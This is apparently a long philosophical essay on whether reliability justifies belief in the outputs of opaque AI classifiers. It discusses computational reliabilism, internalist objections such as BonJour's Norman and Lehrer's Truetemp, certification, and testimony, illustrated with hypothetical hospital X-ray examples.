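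A strict reliabilist would reply that nothing needs to be transmitted. If the classifier is right often enough, that fact justifies the doctor's belief, and the indicators only help people who want to check. This reply works for Goldman's theory but less well for computational reliabilism, because Durán and Formanek require people to have reasons for thinking their tests are reliable.

### Whether the inside matters

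Alvarado also questions whether anyone can judge an artifact reliable without considering its "endogenous features", meaning its internal ones. A mercury thermometer shows why ignoring them might be a problem. It may have given correct readings for twenty years in a mild climate, but that record doesn't show whether it will work in a Siberian winter. Anyone who knows it contains mercury can work out that it will fail at about −39°C, when mercury freezes. Nobody knows enough about the inside of the classifier to make a similar prediction.

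Reliabilists can point out that people rely on experts without such knowledge. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, borrow an example from Richard Feldman in which two bird-watchers both correctly believe they have seen a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert is comparing the bird with the many species they remember. Only the expert is justified, even though the expert couldn't describe their mental steps. Smart and colleagues think a well-trained bird classifier can justify belief in the same way.

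Duede (2022) argues that belief in the reliability of deep learning can't be reduced to the kinds of reasons people have for relying on instruments or experts. The difference is clearest when conditions change. People can use optics to predict when a microscope will blur, and they can often guess which birds will confuse an expert bird-watcher, who sees much as they do. They can't predict in either of these ways when a classifier will make mistakes after it moves to another hospital.

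Durán's best reply is to concede part of the point. The 2026 chapter already counts the choice of a network's architecture and the scientific concepts built into it as indicators, and these are partly facts about the system's internals. A computational reliabilist can use such facts and deny only that someone must trace how each output arose. This position is reasonable, but it is closer to transparency than Durán's contrast between transparency and computational reliabilism suggests.

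### Errors that nobody can place

Alvarado's other challenge is "error-related opacity". Even someone who knows how often a system fails may not know when or why it does. Durán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who complains that when deep learning fails, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong". Alvarado (2021) claims in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in machine learning doesn't come from the limitations of the people who use it. If so, training doctors better would not remove it.

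The University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, an article about Alvarado's work, mentions a well-known model that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. If the test pictures also showed wolves in snow and huskies elsewhere, the model would get a high score that didn't reveal the problem.

Hospital A's results could conceal something similar. The classifier misread 32 of the 1,600 standard images. Suppose all 32 came from a group of 40 patients with an old type of pacemaker. The classifier would then be right for only 20% of those patients, but for everyone else with a standard image. At a heart clinic where half the patients had the pacemaker, its accuracy on standard images would be 60%, not 98%.

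The staff at A could discover this by looking through the 32 images, without examining the model's weights. So finding hidden errors doesn't always require access to the inside of a model, but it does require labels and someone who thinks to check for pacemakers. A reliabilist can correctly add that radiologists make unexplained mistakes too. But radiologists differ in which images they misread, whereas identical copies of a classifier make the same mistakes at every hospital that installs them.

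### One egregious error

Humphreys, who gave the standard definition of opacity, objected to judging learned models only by counting their errors. In a 2020 talk that Durán discusses, Humphreys argued that an error can be so egregious that people should stop treating a system as a source of knowledge, and called such cases "statistically insignificant but serious errors". One more error among many thousands of outputs barely changes the proportion that are right, so if Humphreys is correct, that proportion can't be all that matters.

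Durán illustrates the problem using the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software tried to convert a 64-bit number representing horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the conversion failed because the number exceeded the 16-bit maximum of 32,767. Engineers had reused this code from Ariane 4 without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight. Durán considers the failure statistically insignificant because the system had worked on every earlier occasion.

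But the failure was rare only if we include Ariane 4's flights. Ariane 5 flew differently, and its velocity would have caused the same failure on every flight, so the software's propensity to succeed on those flights was close to zero. A reliabilist can therefore call it unreliable without giving extra weight to the seriousness of the error. The engineers' mistake was to rely on the software's success on Ariane 4 when they needed it to work on Ariane 5.

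Durán's other example is a better test of Humphreys's claim. A face recognition program used by the police almost always identifies the right suspect, but one day makes an egregious misidentification. Durán says that no moral or political feature defines egregious errors, and assumes that the relevant community can recognise them. If "egregious" meant "harmful", the example might only be a reason to be careful about arresting people.

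Such an error may instead matter as evidence of how the program works. Humphreys says that serious errors can undermine the belief that an agent "truly knows what they are talking about". Suppose a radiologist is 90% confident that a classifier responds to signs of disease in the lungs and 10% confident that it responds to chest drains. The classifier then reports severe disease in a patient who has a drain but whose lungs are obviously healthy. If the chance of seeing such an error is 1% for a classifier that responds to signs of disease and 50% for one that responds to drains, the radiologist should now be about 85% confident that this one responds to drains.

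That single error hardly affects the classifier's score, but it is strong evidence that the classifier will do badly wherever drains and disease don't occur together. A reliabilist can accept this, because the error is a reason to think that the classifier's reliability was always low for some range of cases, and doesn't itself remove any reliability the classifier has.

Durán also thinks Humphreys asks for more certainty than any theory can provide. All algorithms make errors, and some will be serious. BenevolentAI's suggestion of baricitinib for COVID-19 carried risks for patients with weak immune systems, but Durán maintains that the system remained reliable for other patients. A serious failure can thus narrow the range of cases in which people should consider a system reliable.

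### Bad luck and changed conditions

Some serious errors are random, as when a temporary hardware fault corrupts a calculation. To identify these, Durán's condition against bad luck has people run the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, bad luck is very unlikely and the fault is probably systematic. If the error was only bad luck, people can still regard the algorithm as reliable.

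This condition is little help with an image classifier, which normally gives the same output for the same image, so nearly all its errors would count as systematic. It is more useful for a language model that chooses words partly at random, although someone still has to notice the error before repeating the run. The condition also cannot be tested on Ariane 5, because the rocket broke up and cannot be relaunched. When a reviewer pointed this out, Durán reclassified Ariane 5 as a case in which people had relied on an incorrect indicator.

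Durán introduces conditionally reliable indicators to address systematic errors caused by changed conditions. On his account, an indicator confers reliability in a new context if the methods, standards and breadth of application behind it are also reliable in that context. This differs from Goldman's conditional reliability, which is reliability given true inputs.

Durán applies this to the face recognition program that fails on people in masks. The indicator for its method includes the condition that nothing covers the face, which no longer holds when people start wearing masks at a border crossing. Officials should then suspend their view that the program is reliable until the masks come off or engineers replace the method with one that also works for covered faces. Durán compares this to seeing a barn, which people do reliably on a clear day but not in fog.

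As a rule for when to suspend judgement, the clause needs "only if" as well as "if", since otherwise it implies nothing about indicators whose methods fail in the new context. Durán evidently intends the stronger version. It implies that A's test score supports the classifier's reliability at hospital B if and only if the methods behind that score are also reliable at B. This is plausible, but the doctor doesn't know whether those methods are reliable at B, and the clause provides no way to find out.

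It seems more helpful in Durán's example because a border guard can see a mask, and so can check whether the condition holds without knowing whether the program has identified the traveller correctly. A doctor at hospital B can similarly see that an image is portable. But Brandt at hospital C can't see that the supplier has altered the sharpening software, so nothing prompts Brandt to suspend anything. Also, a program that measures mouths will obviously have trouble with masks, whereas a classifier might depend on almost any feature of an image, and its opacity makes it hard to list every condition to check.

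Checking for the usual signal can mislead. Smart and colleagues give the example of dragonflies, which find water by how it polarises light. Crude oil polarises light much more strongly than water, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck.

Durán's clause leaves open whether a hospital must show that conditions are the same before its doctors trust a classifier, or may assume they are the same until someone shows otherwise. If Hospital B must show it first, its doctors would have to suspend judgement from the day they installed the classifier. So would doctors at most hospitals that buy one from elsewhere, including those where it works well. If hospitals may assume it, Brandt will go on believing a classifier that is right 55% of the time.

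### Better indicators and public debate

Sometimes the conditions haven't changed and people were relying on the wrong indicator from the start. Durán's anti-defeat clause allows a person to keep relying on an indicator unless using another available one would lead them to give up their belief in the output. This clause closely resembles Goldman's clause about other available processes. For Wu and Zhang's face classifier, an indicator that excludes facial traits and draws on social or psychological theories of crime would replace one based on the shape of a person's mouth and nose.

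The clause affects which beliefs are justified at hospital B. Suppose that justification requires 90% reliability and that a doctor there has heard only about the classifier's overall score of 95%. The doctor could also look up hospital A's separate results for portable images, where the figure of 83% would be a reason to stop accepting the classifier's outputs. The overall score is then no longer a good enough reason for beliefs about those images. But Brandt has no better indicator to consult until someone labels images at hospital C, so the clause allows Brandt to keep relying on the old test report.

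Durán also considers cases in which an indicator is missing. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, wrongly flagged a patient called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody had checked whether the program could tell pets' prescriptions from their owner's. Durán thinks technical tests are unlikely to reveal a gap that nobody has thought of, and gives social assessment a larger role. In his view, doctors and researchers should debate a system's outputs and cross-check critical ones, and their judgement can sometimes override other indicators.

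Having more people examine a system is a good way to discover problems like this, but letting their judgement override other indicators is riskier for a theory that ties justification to truth. Durán writes that if the relevant community confirms NarxCare's reliability, this can override the reasons for withdrawing trust after Kathryn's case. If the community has found that such mistakes are rare, it has provided more evidence, but otherwise its approval doesn't make the program's other outputs more accurate. Durán acknowledges that the proposal partly returns to a human-centred theory of knowledge and inherits the conflicts of any social debate.

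### The person reading the screen

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism measures the reliability of the wrong thing. They reason that the theory is about whether people's beliefs are justified, and those beliefs result from both what a computer does and how a person interprets it. People interpret the same output differently, so the reliability of the whole process also differs between them.

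They give the example of a rescue robot whose screen shows the words "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that there is definitely a door ahead, whereas someone who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious. The robot also maps radiation, but it currently detects radiation only from solid objects, so a police officer in a contaminated laboratory could be badly mistaken about which areas are safe. An officer who understands this limitation can form reliable beliefs from the same map.

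The effect can be large. For example, on the 400 portable images at hospital A, the classifier makes 68 mistakes and a radiologist working alone makes 60. One doctor accepts every output. Another, who reads the images as accurately as the radiologist, forms a belief only when the classifier's output matches the doctor's own reading, and otherwise orders a CT scan.

| How the doctor uses the classifier | Beliefs formed | True beliefs | Share true |
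|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every output | 400 | 332 | 83% |
| Requires agreement, and about 10 images mislead both | 292 | 282 | 97% |
| Requires agreement, and 40 images mislead both | 352 | 312 | 89% |

If the two made their errors independently, we would expect about ten shared mistakes. If they share 40, agreement is weaker evidence, because the images that mislead the classifier tend to mislead the doctor as well. The second doctor is more reliable in either case, but can't tell how much more without labels.

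Durán can accept most of this. A note in the 2025 paper already counts an algorithm's use as part of the process, and the later work with Ferrario and Facchini evaluates whole teams. Schmidt and Blatt reply that the note doesn't explore the consequences. One is that "Is this classifier reliable?" has no single answer when the question is about justified belief. Another is that the generality problem returns for users. The relevant group could be average doctors, trained radiologists, or trained radiologists at the end of a night shift, and Schmidt and Blatt don't give a rule for choosing.

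### How reliable is reliable enough

Schmidt and Blatt also object that computational reliabilism doesn't explain how to set the threshold for reliability. They think the threshold should rise with the moral stakes, provided that practical matters can affect whether someone has knowledge or a justified belief, a view called pragmatic encroachment.

In the usual example, you want to deposit a cheque on Friday, but the queue at the bank is long, so you go home, remembering that the bank is open on Saturdays. If missing the deposit would cost you only a small fee, it seems right to say that you know the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, many people would say you don't know until you have checked the opening hours, even though your evidence is the same in both cases.

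Schmidt and Blatt conclude that a medical classifier must yield a high rate of true beliefs. They also conclude that hospitals may need to set separate limits for false alarms and missed patients, and for different social groups. The person who vouches for the classifier must also give better reasons when more is at stake.

Opponents of pragmatic encroachment can explain the same caution by separating belief from action. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the disease, *G* the good done by treating a sick patient, and *H* the harm done by treating a healthy one. Treating has a positive expected value when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which is equivalent to

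*p* > *H* / (*G* + *H*).

On portable images at hospital A, a positive report was correct 57% of the time. If a needed CT scan does nine times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm, the doctor should order a scan when the report has more than a 10% chance of being correct, so this report is enough. If an unnecessary operation does three times as much harm as a needed one does good, the threshold for operating is 75%, and the report isn't enough. The stakes determine what the doctor should do, but they don't change how strongly the report supports the belief.

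This seems the better account for hospitals. If the stakes changed the justification itself, one doctor could be justified and another not, even with the same evidence about the same patient, just because one was considering a scan and the other an operation. Schmidt and Blatt are still right that nobody can choose a useful threshold without knowing what people will do with the outputs. Both accounts need an estimate of how often the classifier is right at B.

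### Relying on certifiers

Few doctors can assess a neural network themselves. Durán and Formanek list expert knowledge as a source of reliability, but Schmidt and Blatt object that they concentrate on individual experts, and outsiders find it hard to choose between experts. Most users need certifiers, institutions that test systems against public standards while other experts scrutinise the certifiers' work.

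Certifiers in turn need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, a description of a system's main parts, how they interact, which problems the developers expect in particular uses, and how they have addressed them. Schmidt and Blatt cite Alvarado on the need to understand where errors could come from, and conclude that computational reliabilism can't avoid every demand for transparency. They note that the European Union's AI Act already requires technical documentation for general-purpose models. Certification should also cover user training, since the officer with the radiation map is part of the process.

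A certificate has the same limits as the tests behind it. If a certifier approved the classifier using only hospital A's images, the certificate gives hospital B little information beyond what was in A's own report. It could still be useful if it listed the scanners, kinds of image and exact software version it covered. The supplier's change at hospital C would then have invalidated the certificate, and the hospital could have warned Brandt even though nothing looked different on the screen. A certifier could also address the problem directly by labelling a sample of B's images.

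Users also need some reason to trust the certifier. Schmidt and Blatt think users in liberal democracies usually have one, because free speech allows people to expose misconduct. Public scrutiny is a reasonable safeguard against a dishonest certifier, but it is much less likely to reveal that an honest certifier tested the classifier on the wrong kind of patients.

### Whether to use the classifier at all

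Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify belief in an opaque model's output. They think that this is how people already treat machine learning in practice, and that calls for explanations are probably misplaced if the only aim is to justify belief. Their objection is about using the output to make decisions that seriously affect people:

1. Such decisions need moral justification.
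2. Moral justification requires that people can contest a decision and that someone is accountable for it.
3. The reliability of an opaque model doesn't provide either.
4. Reliability therefore doesn't morally justify using the model.

The main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. A prisoner can't tell the program about extenuating circumstances, and a statistic about 10,000 similar prisoners doesn't explain why this one should be a danger. The University of Oregon article describes Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner who was denied parole because of an algorithm's risk score.

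A reliabilist has no reason to reject the conclusion. Durán and Jongsma already hold that a justified belief doesn't by itself justify acting on it. The argument also doesn't rule out opaque models, because a prisoner can contest a decision before a parole board even if the program is opaque. Smart and colleagues recommend a similar "moral wrapper" of human procedures that let people challenge outputs and make someone answerable for them.

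Smart and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the justification of moral knowledge can't be reliabilist, but their argument doesn't establish this. A parole board needs to hear appeals because it has power over other people. It doesn't follow that a person who reliably recognises cruelty is justified in believing an act is cruel only after someone has had a chance to object.

Procedures for appeal don't make reliability unimportant, either. Smart and colleagues advise users to check periodically that a model still fits the population it serves, which is hard at hospital B without labels. Appeals could supply a few labels, since a patient who disputes a diagnosis may get a CT scan. But patients told they are ill have more reason to ask for a second opinion than patients told they are well, so appeals would mostly uncover false alarms. On the 400 portable images at hospital A, the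 classifier missed 32 sick patients, nearly as many as the 36 false alarms it raised.

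## Internalist objections to believing without reasons

Computational reliabilism requires somebody to have evidence that an algorithm works. Under Goldman's less demanding theory, a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer has never asked whether the process is reliable. Many internalists think this is the theory's main mistake. They hold that people need a reason to rely on a source before they are justified in believing it, however often it is right.

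### Norman and Truetemp

In Laurence BonJour's 1980 example, a man called Norman has perfectly reliable clairvoyance. He has no evidence for or against the possibility of such a power, or for or against having it himself. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of the case, no image or feeling accompanies the belief.

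Keith Lehrer's example replaces the psychic power with a machine. A man called Truetemp has brain surgery, and the surgeon secretly implants a device that measures the temperature and produces matching thoughts. In Beddor's version, Truetemp later has the thought that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and believes it without checking.

The objection to reliabilism runs as follows:

1. Norman's belief comes from a reliable process.
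2. Norman has no reason to think that the process is reliable, and no other reason to think that the president is in New York.
3. A belief is unjustified if the believer has no such reason.
4. Norman's belief is therefore unjustified.
5. So a reliable process isn't enough to justify a belief.

BonJour defends the verdict on Norman with a dilemma. If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he has no evidence for that belief, so both it and any belief about the president that rests on it are irrational. If he doesn't believe he is clairvoyant, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, so he should treat his belief about the president's location as a hunch and drop it.

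The third premise should not require people to have reasons to trust their own faculties. A two-year-old who sees a dog has no views about the reliability of eyesight but is surely justified in believing that there is a dog. Internalists usually answer that the child's visual experience is itself a reason, whereas Norman has only the belief itself. Requiring a reason for trust is more plausible with instruments. Grindrod (2019), in *Computational Beliefs*, quotes Ernest Sosa's view that we are justified by default in accepting what our senses deliver, but need "a rational basis for accepting the deliverances of our instruments".

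### A user who knows nothing about the model

Suppose a doctor called Castro starts work at a clinic and opens an X-ray. A program that nobody has mentioned puts the word "effusion" beside it. The program displays no name, maker or manual. Its reports of effusion are in fact right 95% of the time, at this clinic and everywhere else. Castro believes the report without further thought.

Under Goldman's clause for inferences, Castro's belief about the patient is justified, because conclusions about patients inferred from the screen are true 95% of the time. Yet Castro seems to have no more reason for this belief than Norman has for his.

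Grindrod considers a similar user, Bertrand, who finds a new app on his phone. The app tells him when somebody has read one of his journal articles and whether they liked it, but not how it works, how accurate it is or who made it. Grindrod thinks Bertrand has no default justification for believing the app. This still seems true if the app is never wrong, which would make Bertrand a close counterpart of Norman.

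Few users are as ignorant as Truetemp. The doctor at hospital B knows that another hospital tested the classifier on 2,000 images. Even a patient who has never heard of the test knows that hospitals don't install software at random. These people are more like a Truetemp whose surgeon has told him about the device and how well it did in trials. Once he knows that, it seems reasonable for him to believe that it is exactly 74.5 degrees.

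The verdict on Norman therefore doesn't apply to most users, but the internalist demand for a reason still applies to them. A user who knows only that somebody tested the system, but not where, on which patients or with what result, has a weak reason to trust it.

### Lists, origins and character

Goldman replied in 1992 with approved-list reliabilism, a theory of how people judge beliefs. People observe which ways of forming beliefs tend to succeed and build mental lists of approved and disapproved ones. They judge a belief by whether the process behind it matches or closely resembles one on either list. Clairvoyance resembles extrasensory perception, which many people disapprove of, so they call Norman's belief unjustified even after hearing that his power never fails.

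A computer program could resemble items on either list. Most people approve of calculators and route planners but not of horoscope apps, and Grindrod doubts that a dating site can justify a user's belief that they have met a good match. Castro's program is more like a calculator or route planner, and Bertrand's app is more like a horoscope app or dating site, which may explain why people would judge Castro less harshly than Bertrand.

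But the lists record what people think is reliable, so we can't use them to settle whether Castro's belief is justified. In one version of the theory, the truth of "Castro is justified" depends on the speaker's list. A radiologist who has seen such programs fail and a patient who has only seen the advertisements could then disagree and both be right.

Two answers to the new evil demon problem help critics of Castro even less. Indexical reliabilism can exclude Norman, because clairvoyance doesn't work in the actual world. But nobody in the actual world has Truetemp's implant, and Beddor points out that it works in the most similar worlds where somebody does. Truetemp's beliefs are also justified on theories that appeal to a process's function, since the surgeon designed the implant to record the temperature. Castro's program works in the actual world and presumably has the function of detecting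 effusions, so Castro is justified on both kinds of theory.

Lyons thinks Norman's beliefs are unjustified because of where his power came from. On this view, a non-inferential belief is justified only if it is reliably formed and comes from a "primal system". Such a system develops through a combination of learning and innate constraints, and its outputs don't result from reasoning the person could introspect. Eyesight qualifies, but Truetemp's implant does not. Lyons suspects readers imagine that Norman got his power from radioactive waste or a surgical prank. By contrast, an alien called Nyrmoon, whose species evolved clairvoyance, seems to have justified beliefs.

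Beddor doubts that origins matter this much. Nyrmoon's cousin Noramoon was born without the family's clairvoyance, but exposure to radioactive waste an hour later gave her an even more reliable version. Lyons's theory implies that only Nyrmoon is justified, while Beddor is inclined to say that both are. Lyons's extra condition doesn't apply to Castro's belief about the patient anyway, because that belief results from inference. Castro reads the screen by eyesight and then makes a conditionally reliable inference.

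John Greco's agent reliabilism comes closer to separating careful users from careless ones. It requires a belief to come from stable, reliable dispositions that fit in with the rest of the person's thinking. A radiologist who has used a classifier for years, compares it with their own reading and stops relying on it when they keep conflicting has such a disposition, but Castro does not have one on the first morning. Beddor objects that Norman might have clairvoyant beliefs every day, all consistent with his other beliefs, and still seem unjustified. Greco also suggests that a well-integrated disposition must respond to counterevidence, which raises the question of whether Norman has any.

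### Evidence that Norman overlooks

Goldman argued in 1986 that Norman should conclude he probably isn't clairvoyant. If he were, he would probably have noticed by now that he often believed things for no apparent reason and that most of them turned out to be true, but he hasn't. Truetemp likewise has excellent reason to think that people can't feel the temperature to the nearest half degree. If a justified belief must be free of defeaters as well as reliably formed, neither man's belief is justified.

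Beddor tests this diagnosis by imagining Norman as a baby. Lying in his crib, he sees his mother, hears the dog, and believes by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. He hasn't lived long enough to infer anything from the lack of evidence. Beddor is inclined to say the baby's belief is justified, and thinks it is at least better off than the adult's.

Bertrand clearly has a defeater. An app has no obvious way to find out whether a stranger enjoyed an article, and anyone with a phone knows that some apps don't work as advertised. Castro's background knowledge mostly counts in the program's favour. X-rays contain information about effusions, and clinics have little reason to install a diagnostic program that doesn't work. Castro is therefore probably still justified under a no-defeater condition.

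It would also mean that a user who knew too little about software to be suspicious would still be justified. Internalists will object that this rewards ignorance. A reliabilist can accept the result for the same reason Beddor accepts it for the baby, although it is more troubling when the believer is an adult who could have asked a colleague.

### Joining reliability with evidence

Comesaña responds that a justified belief must rest on evidence as well as come from a reliable process. Norman's belief pops into his head without any evidence, so it isn't justified on this view. Beddor then supposes that Norman's clairvoyance gives him a particular ringing in the ears whenever the president is in New York. If evidence supports whatever is objectively likely given that evidence, the ringing supports Norman's belief as strongly as anything could, even though Norman has no idea what the ringing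 means.

Beddor adapts a medical example from Comesaña. A trainee doctor sees a pattern of symptoms that only one condition can cause, but doesn't know this because he or she hasn't studied. The symptoms guarantee that the patient has the condition, but they don't justify the trainee in diagnosing it. Castro is slightly better off, because the word "effusion" at least indicates which condition to consider. But Castro still knows no more than the trainee about how often the sign and the condition occur together.

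Because of such cases, Comesaña now measures support by a kind of probability that reliability doesn't explain. This gives sensible verdicts, but Beddor objects that it abandons one of reliabilism's main aims, to explain justification without relying on other notions of the same kind, such as good evidence. Adding "and the person's total evidence supports the belief" to Goldman's theory has the same drawback.

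Beddor sketches two ways to explain evidence in terms of reliability. On the first, Reasons Reliabilism, an experience is a reason to believe something if the person has a reliable process that would lead from that experience to the belief. Further reasons come from conditionally reliable inferences, and a belief is justified if it rests on reasons that other reasons don't defeat. On this view, Norman has a reason to believe that the president is in New York, but his evidence that he isn't clairvoyant defeats it. Castro also has a reason for his belief, and apparently nothing defeats it.

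The second approach counts a degree of confidence as justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce accurate ones. A common measure of accuracy is the squared difference between a person's confidence in a belief and the belief's truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. On portable images at hospital A, 48 of the classifier's 84 positive reports were correct. A doctor who is 95% confident in each of these reports, because the classifier is right about 95% of all images, averages about 0.39. A doctor who is 57% confident averages about 0.24, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

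This approach can also explain why people should take all their evidence into account. Beddor cites Briggs and Pettigrew's proof that, for any plan that doesn't update on the evidence by the standard rule of probability, some plan that does will be more accurate whatever the world is like. The proof adds up the accuracy of a person's confidence before and after the update, and Beddor admits it is unclear why reliabilists should measure accuracy that way.

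Suppose Castro has reason to think that half of all such programs are right 95% of the time when they report an effusion and that the other half are right only 50% of the time. Castro's evidence then supports being 72.5% confident. Weng Hong Tang instead evaluates a person's confidence by whether it matches the objective frequency with which beliefs formed on the same basis are true. If Castro's program is one of the more accurate ones, 95% could be the justified level on this theory, even if Castro chose it by luck. Beddor doubts that such a match is enough for justification, because the trainee doctor could also arrive at the right percentage by luck.

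### Being justified and showing it

William Alston distinguished being justified in a belief from justifying it, which means giving someone an adequate case for it. People are usually justified in believing that they had breakfast, although few could prove it. Beddor makes a similar point about scepticism. If your senses are reliable, you can be justified in believing what they tell you, and even in believing that they are reliable, without being able to convince someone who doubts both.

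The distinction helps a doctor at hospital A who studied the test report last year and has since forgotten the figures. It helps Norman less, because BonJour's complaint is that Norman himself has no reason for his belief, not that he can't persuade other people.

Hospitals need doctors to hold justified beliefs and to be able to justify them to others. A patient who asks why the doctor believes a diagnosis won't learn much from a success rate that nobody has measured. Durán and Formanek's demand for reasons makes more sense as a requirement on people who have to answer such questions than as a condition on every justified belief.

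### The reasons a user could have

Grindrod argues that believing a learned model always requires a positive reason, because none of the usual sources of justification covers it. Seeing a message in an app justifies a user in believing that the app displays it, but not that it is true. The user doesn't reason from the data either, since the program processes it. Grindrod also denies that the message is testimony, because an app has no beliefs and no intention to communicate. That leaves the kind of belief people form by reading a thermometer or a compass, which requires some reason to think that the instrument works.

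Such reasons are easy to find. A user may have seen the app get things right before, read the maker's claims about its accuracy, or heard from a friend that it is good. Users can also argue that a company wouldn't have released an app that didn't work, though Grindrod admits that this argument is weaker when they are less sure who made it. They don't have to go through the argument every time they use the app, as long as their other beliefs support relying on it.

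Grindrod thinks it may be easier to have such reasons about apps than about people, because an app follows an algorithm and has no motive to mislead. This was more convincing in 2019 than it is now, because suppliers update their models, often without telling users, and a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Most of the reasons on Grindrod's list also concern how the classifier performed somewhere other than hospital B, as the maker's figures and a friend's recommendation do. A doctor's own experience at hospital B helps little unless the doctor finds out which of the classifier's reports were right.

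### Instruments and experts

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) asks whether people's reasons for relying on deep learning are of a familiar kind. Duede doubts that past success is reason enough and considers two other models for this reliance, the scientific instrument and the expert.

Some instruments depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation frees an electron from a gas, that electron frees others, and the resulting cascade produces a measurable charge. People can rely on such a process without understanding it. Astronomers used telescopes before they had an adequate theory of refraction, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before chemists had the idea of pH. They needed only good reason to think that some regular physical process connected the instrument to the thing it measured. Duede argues that a neural network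 is different because its output depends on a mathematical function it has learned. A computer carries out the calculation, but in principle a person could do it by hand.

Other instruments, such as weather simulations, depend on theory. A weather simulation is reliable if its equations are right and its method of solving them is sound, and mathematicians can explain when that method applies. Engineers know which calculation a learned model performs and can run it correctly, but they don't know which general principles, if any, the calculation embodies, so they can't work out where those principles stop applying.

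Experts are reliable because they have good reasons for what they claim. Suppose a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof but knows that the mathematician has a good reputation and that other mathematicians have reviewed the work. Duede calls these higher-order reasons. They count only because somebody can check the first-order reason, the proof itself. A famous hospital may likewise recommend a classifier, and many radiologists may speak well of it, but none of them can check the classifier's reasons for calling an image positive. Duede can grant that it has reasons, as long as nobody can evaluate them.

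The contrast with instruments is less sharp than Duede suggests. An X-ray classifier is the last step in a physical chain that begins with fluid absorbing radiation in a patient's chest, and alchemists couldn't have listed every condition under which litmus works. The contrast with experts depends on the kind of expert. A mathematician can produce a proof, but an experienced radiologist may recognise a disease at a glance and find it hard to explain how. Still, a colleague can ask the radiologist which part of the image looked wrong and then look at it. With a classifier, the colleague has to infer which part mattered from experiments on the model.

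Duede thinks the scientific successes of deep learning show that belief in its reliability can be justified, but in a way that philosophers haven't yet described. This leaves the internalist's question open for the doctor at hospital B, who needs to know what would count as a good enough reason.

### Testimony, trust and reliance

Grindrod's claim that outputs aren't testimony affects who is responsible when they are wrong. If a colleague wrongly tells you that the road home is clear, you can blame the colleague for being careless or dishonest. If a map app makes the same mistake, you are still responsible for having chosen the source, but nobody is responsible for the particular statement. Grindrod calls this an epistemic responsibility gap. The gap is smaller for ordinary instruments such as thermometers, because somebody understands how they work and can investigate if one seems to be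 wrong.

Koskinen (2023) objects to computational reliabilism in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. Scientists depend on work they can't check, and many philosophers think this is acceptable only if they can trust the people who did it. Trust in this sense differs from reliance because it can be betrayed, and only someone who can take responsibility can betray it. When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they trust the people who designed and built it. But if a model is opaque to its own developers, no one can take fully informed responsibility for it. Koskinen calls reliance on such a model "blind", and criticizes Durán and Formanek for not addressing responsibility at all.

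The objection is too strong if it means that nobody can vouch for a thing until somebody understands how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered its main mechanism. The people who test a drug can take responsibility for the tests and for describing the patients. The staff at hospital A could similarly take responsibility for their labels and figures. But they can't vouch for how the classifier performs at hospital B, and nobody else can either until somebody understands how it works or tests it there.

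*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) defends a more generous attitude to what AI systems report about their own inner states. It argues that people who form beliefs and make decisions based on AI outputs already treat those outputs as evidence, and can't consistently refuse to do so in selected areas. It asks people to evaluate these self-reports by the same procedures as other testimony, but doesn't ask them to believe the reports.

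However, a person can rely on something as evidence without treating it as an assertion. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes, as an alternative to its own approach, a view on which a stop-sign detector's output is simply evidence that there is a stop sign, whether or not the output means anything. This view suits an X-ray classifier well, but it suits a language model less well because users can ask the model to explain or defend its answer, as they would ask a colleague.

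*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) sets a higher standard for trusting either kind of system. It compares their outputs to purely statistical evidence that the Blue Bus company was probably responsible for a crash. Such evidence isn't enough to stop investigating or to punish the company. By analogy, users should believe a model's outputs without further inquiry only if they can know that the outputs are true, and a high success rate may not give them that knowledge.

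Grindrod is more optimistic and thinks such beliefs can be knowledge. Some philosophers require knowledge to be sensitive, meaning that the person wouldn't hold the belief if it were false. Grindrod notes that developers may tune a cancer detector to miss few cancers even if it then raises more false alarms, which makes belief in its positive reports less sensitive. On portable images, the classifier at hospital A flagged 36 of 320 healthy patients, or 11%. A doctor who orders a CT scan after a positive report doesn't need to know that the report is true, so the Blue Bus argument mainly affects doctors who wouldn't test further.

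### Explanations as reasons

If users lack reasons because models are opaque, explanations might supply those reasons. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that a better understanding of how models work internally would help people set limits on the range of errors the models could make. Such limits would be especially useful at hospital B, because people could work them out without knowing the right answers for its patients.

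Duede doubts that common explanation methods provide the kind of reason an expert gives. These methods estimate how an output would change if the input changed slightly, and users must then guess what the model is responding to. Scientists evaluating a colleague's argument don't have to infer it from how the colleague would have answered other questions.

People can also discover weaknesses without any explanation. Koskinen describes a small printed patch, designed by Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. It wasn't entirely clear why the patch worked, but developers could take the weakness into account once they knew of it.

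Research on the internal workings of models has advanced since then, though mostly on language models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens", a tool that translates activity in a model's middle layers into the concepts the model is representing there. The original lens averaged over many positions in the text, some of which added noise. The new one sorts the activity into clusters and largely discards those that give poor results. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more often than the original did.

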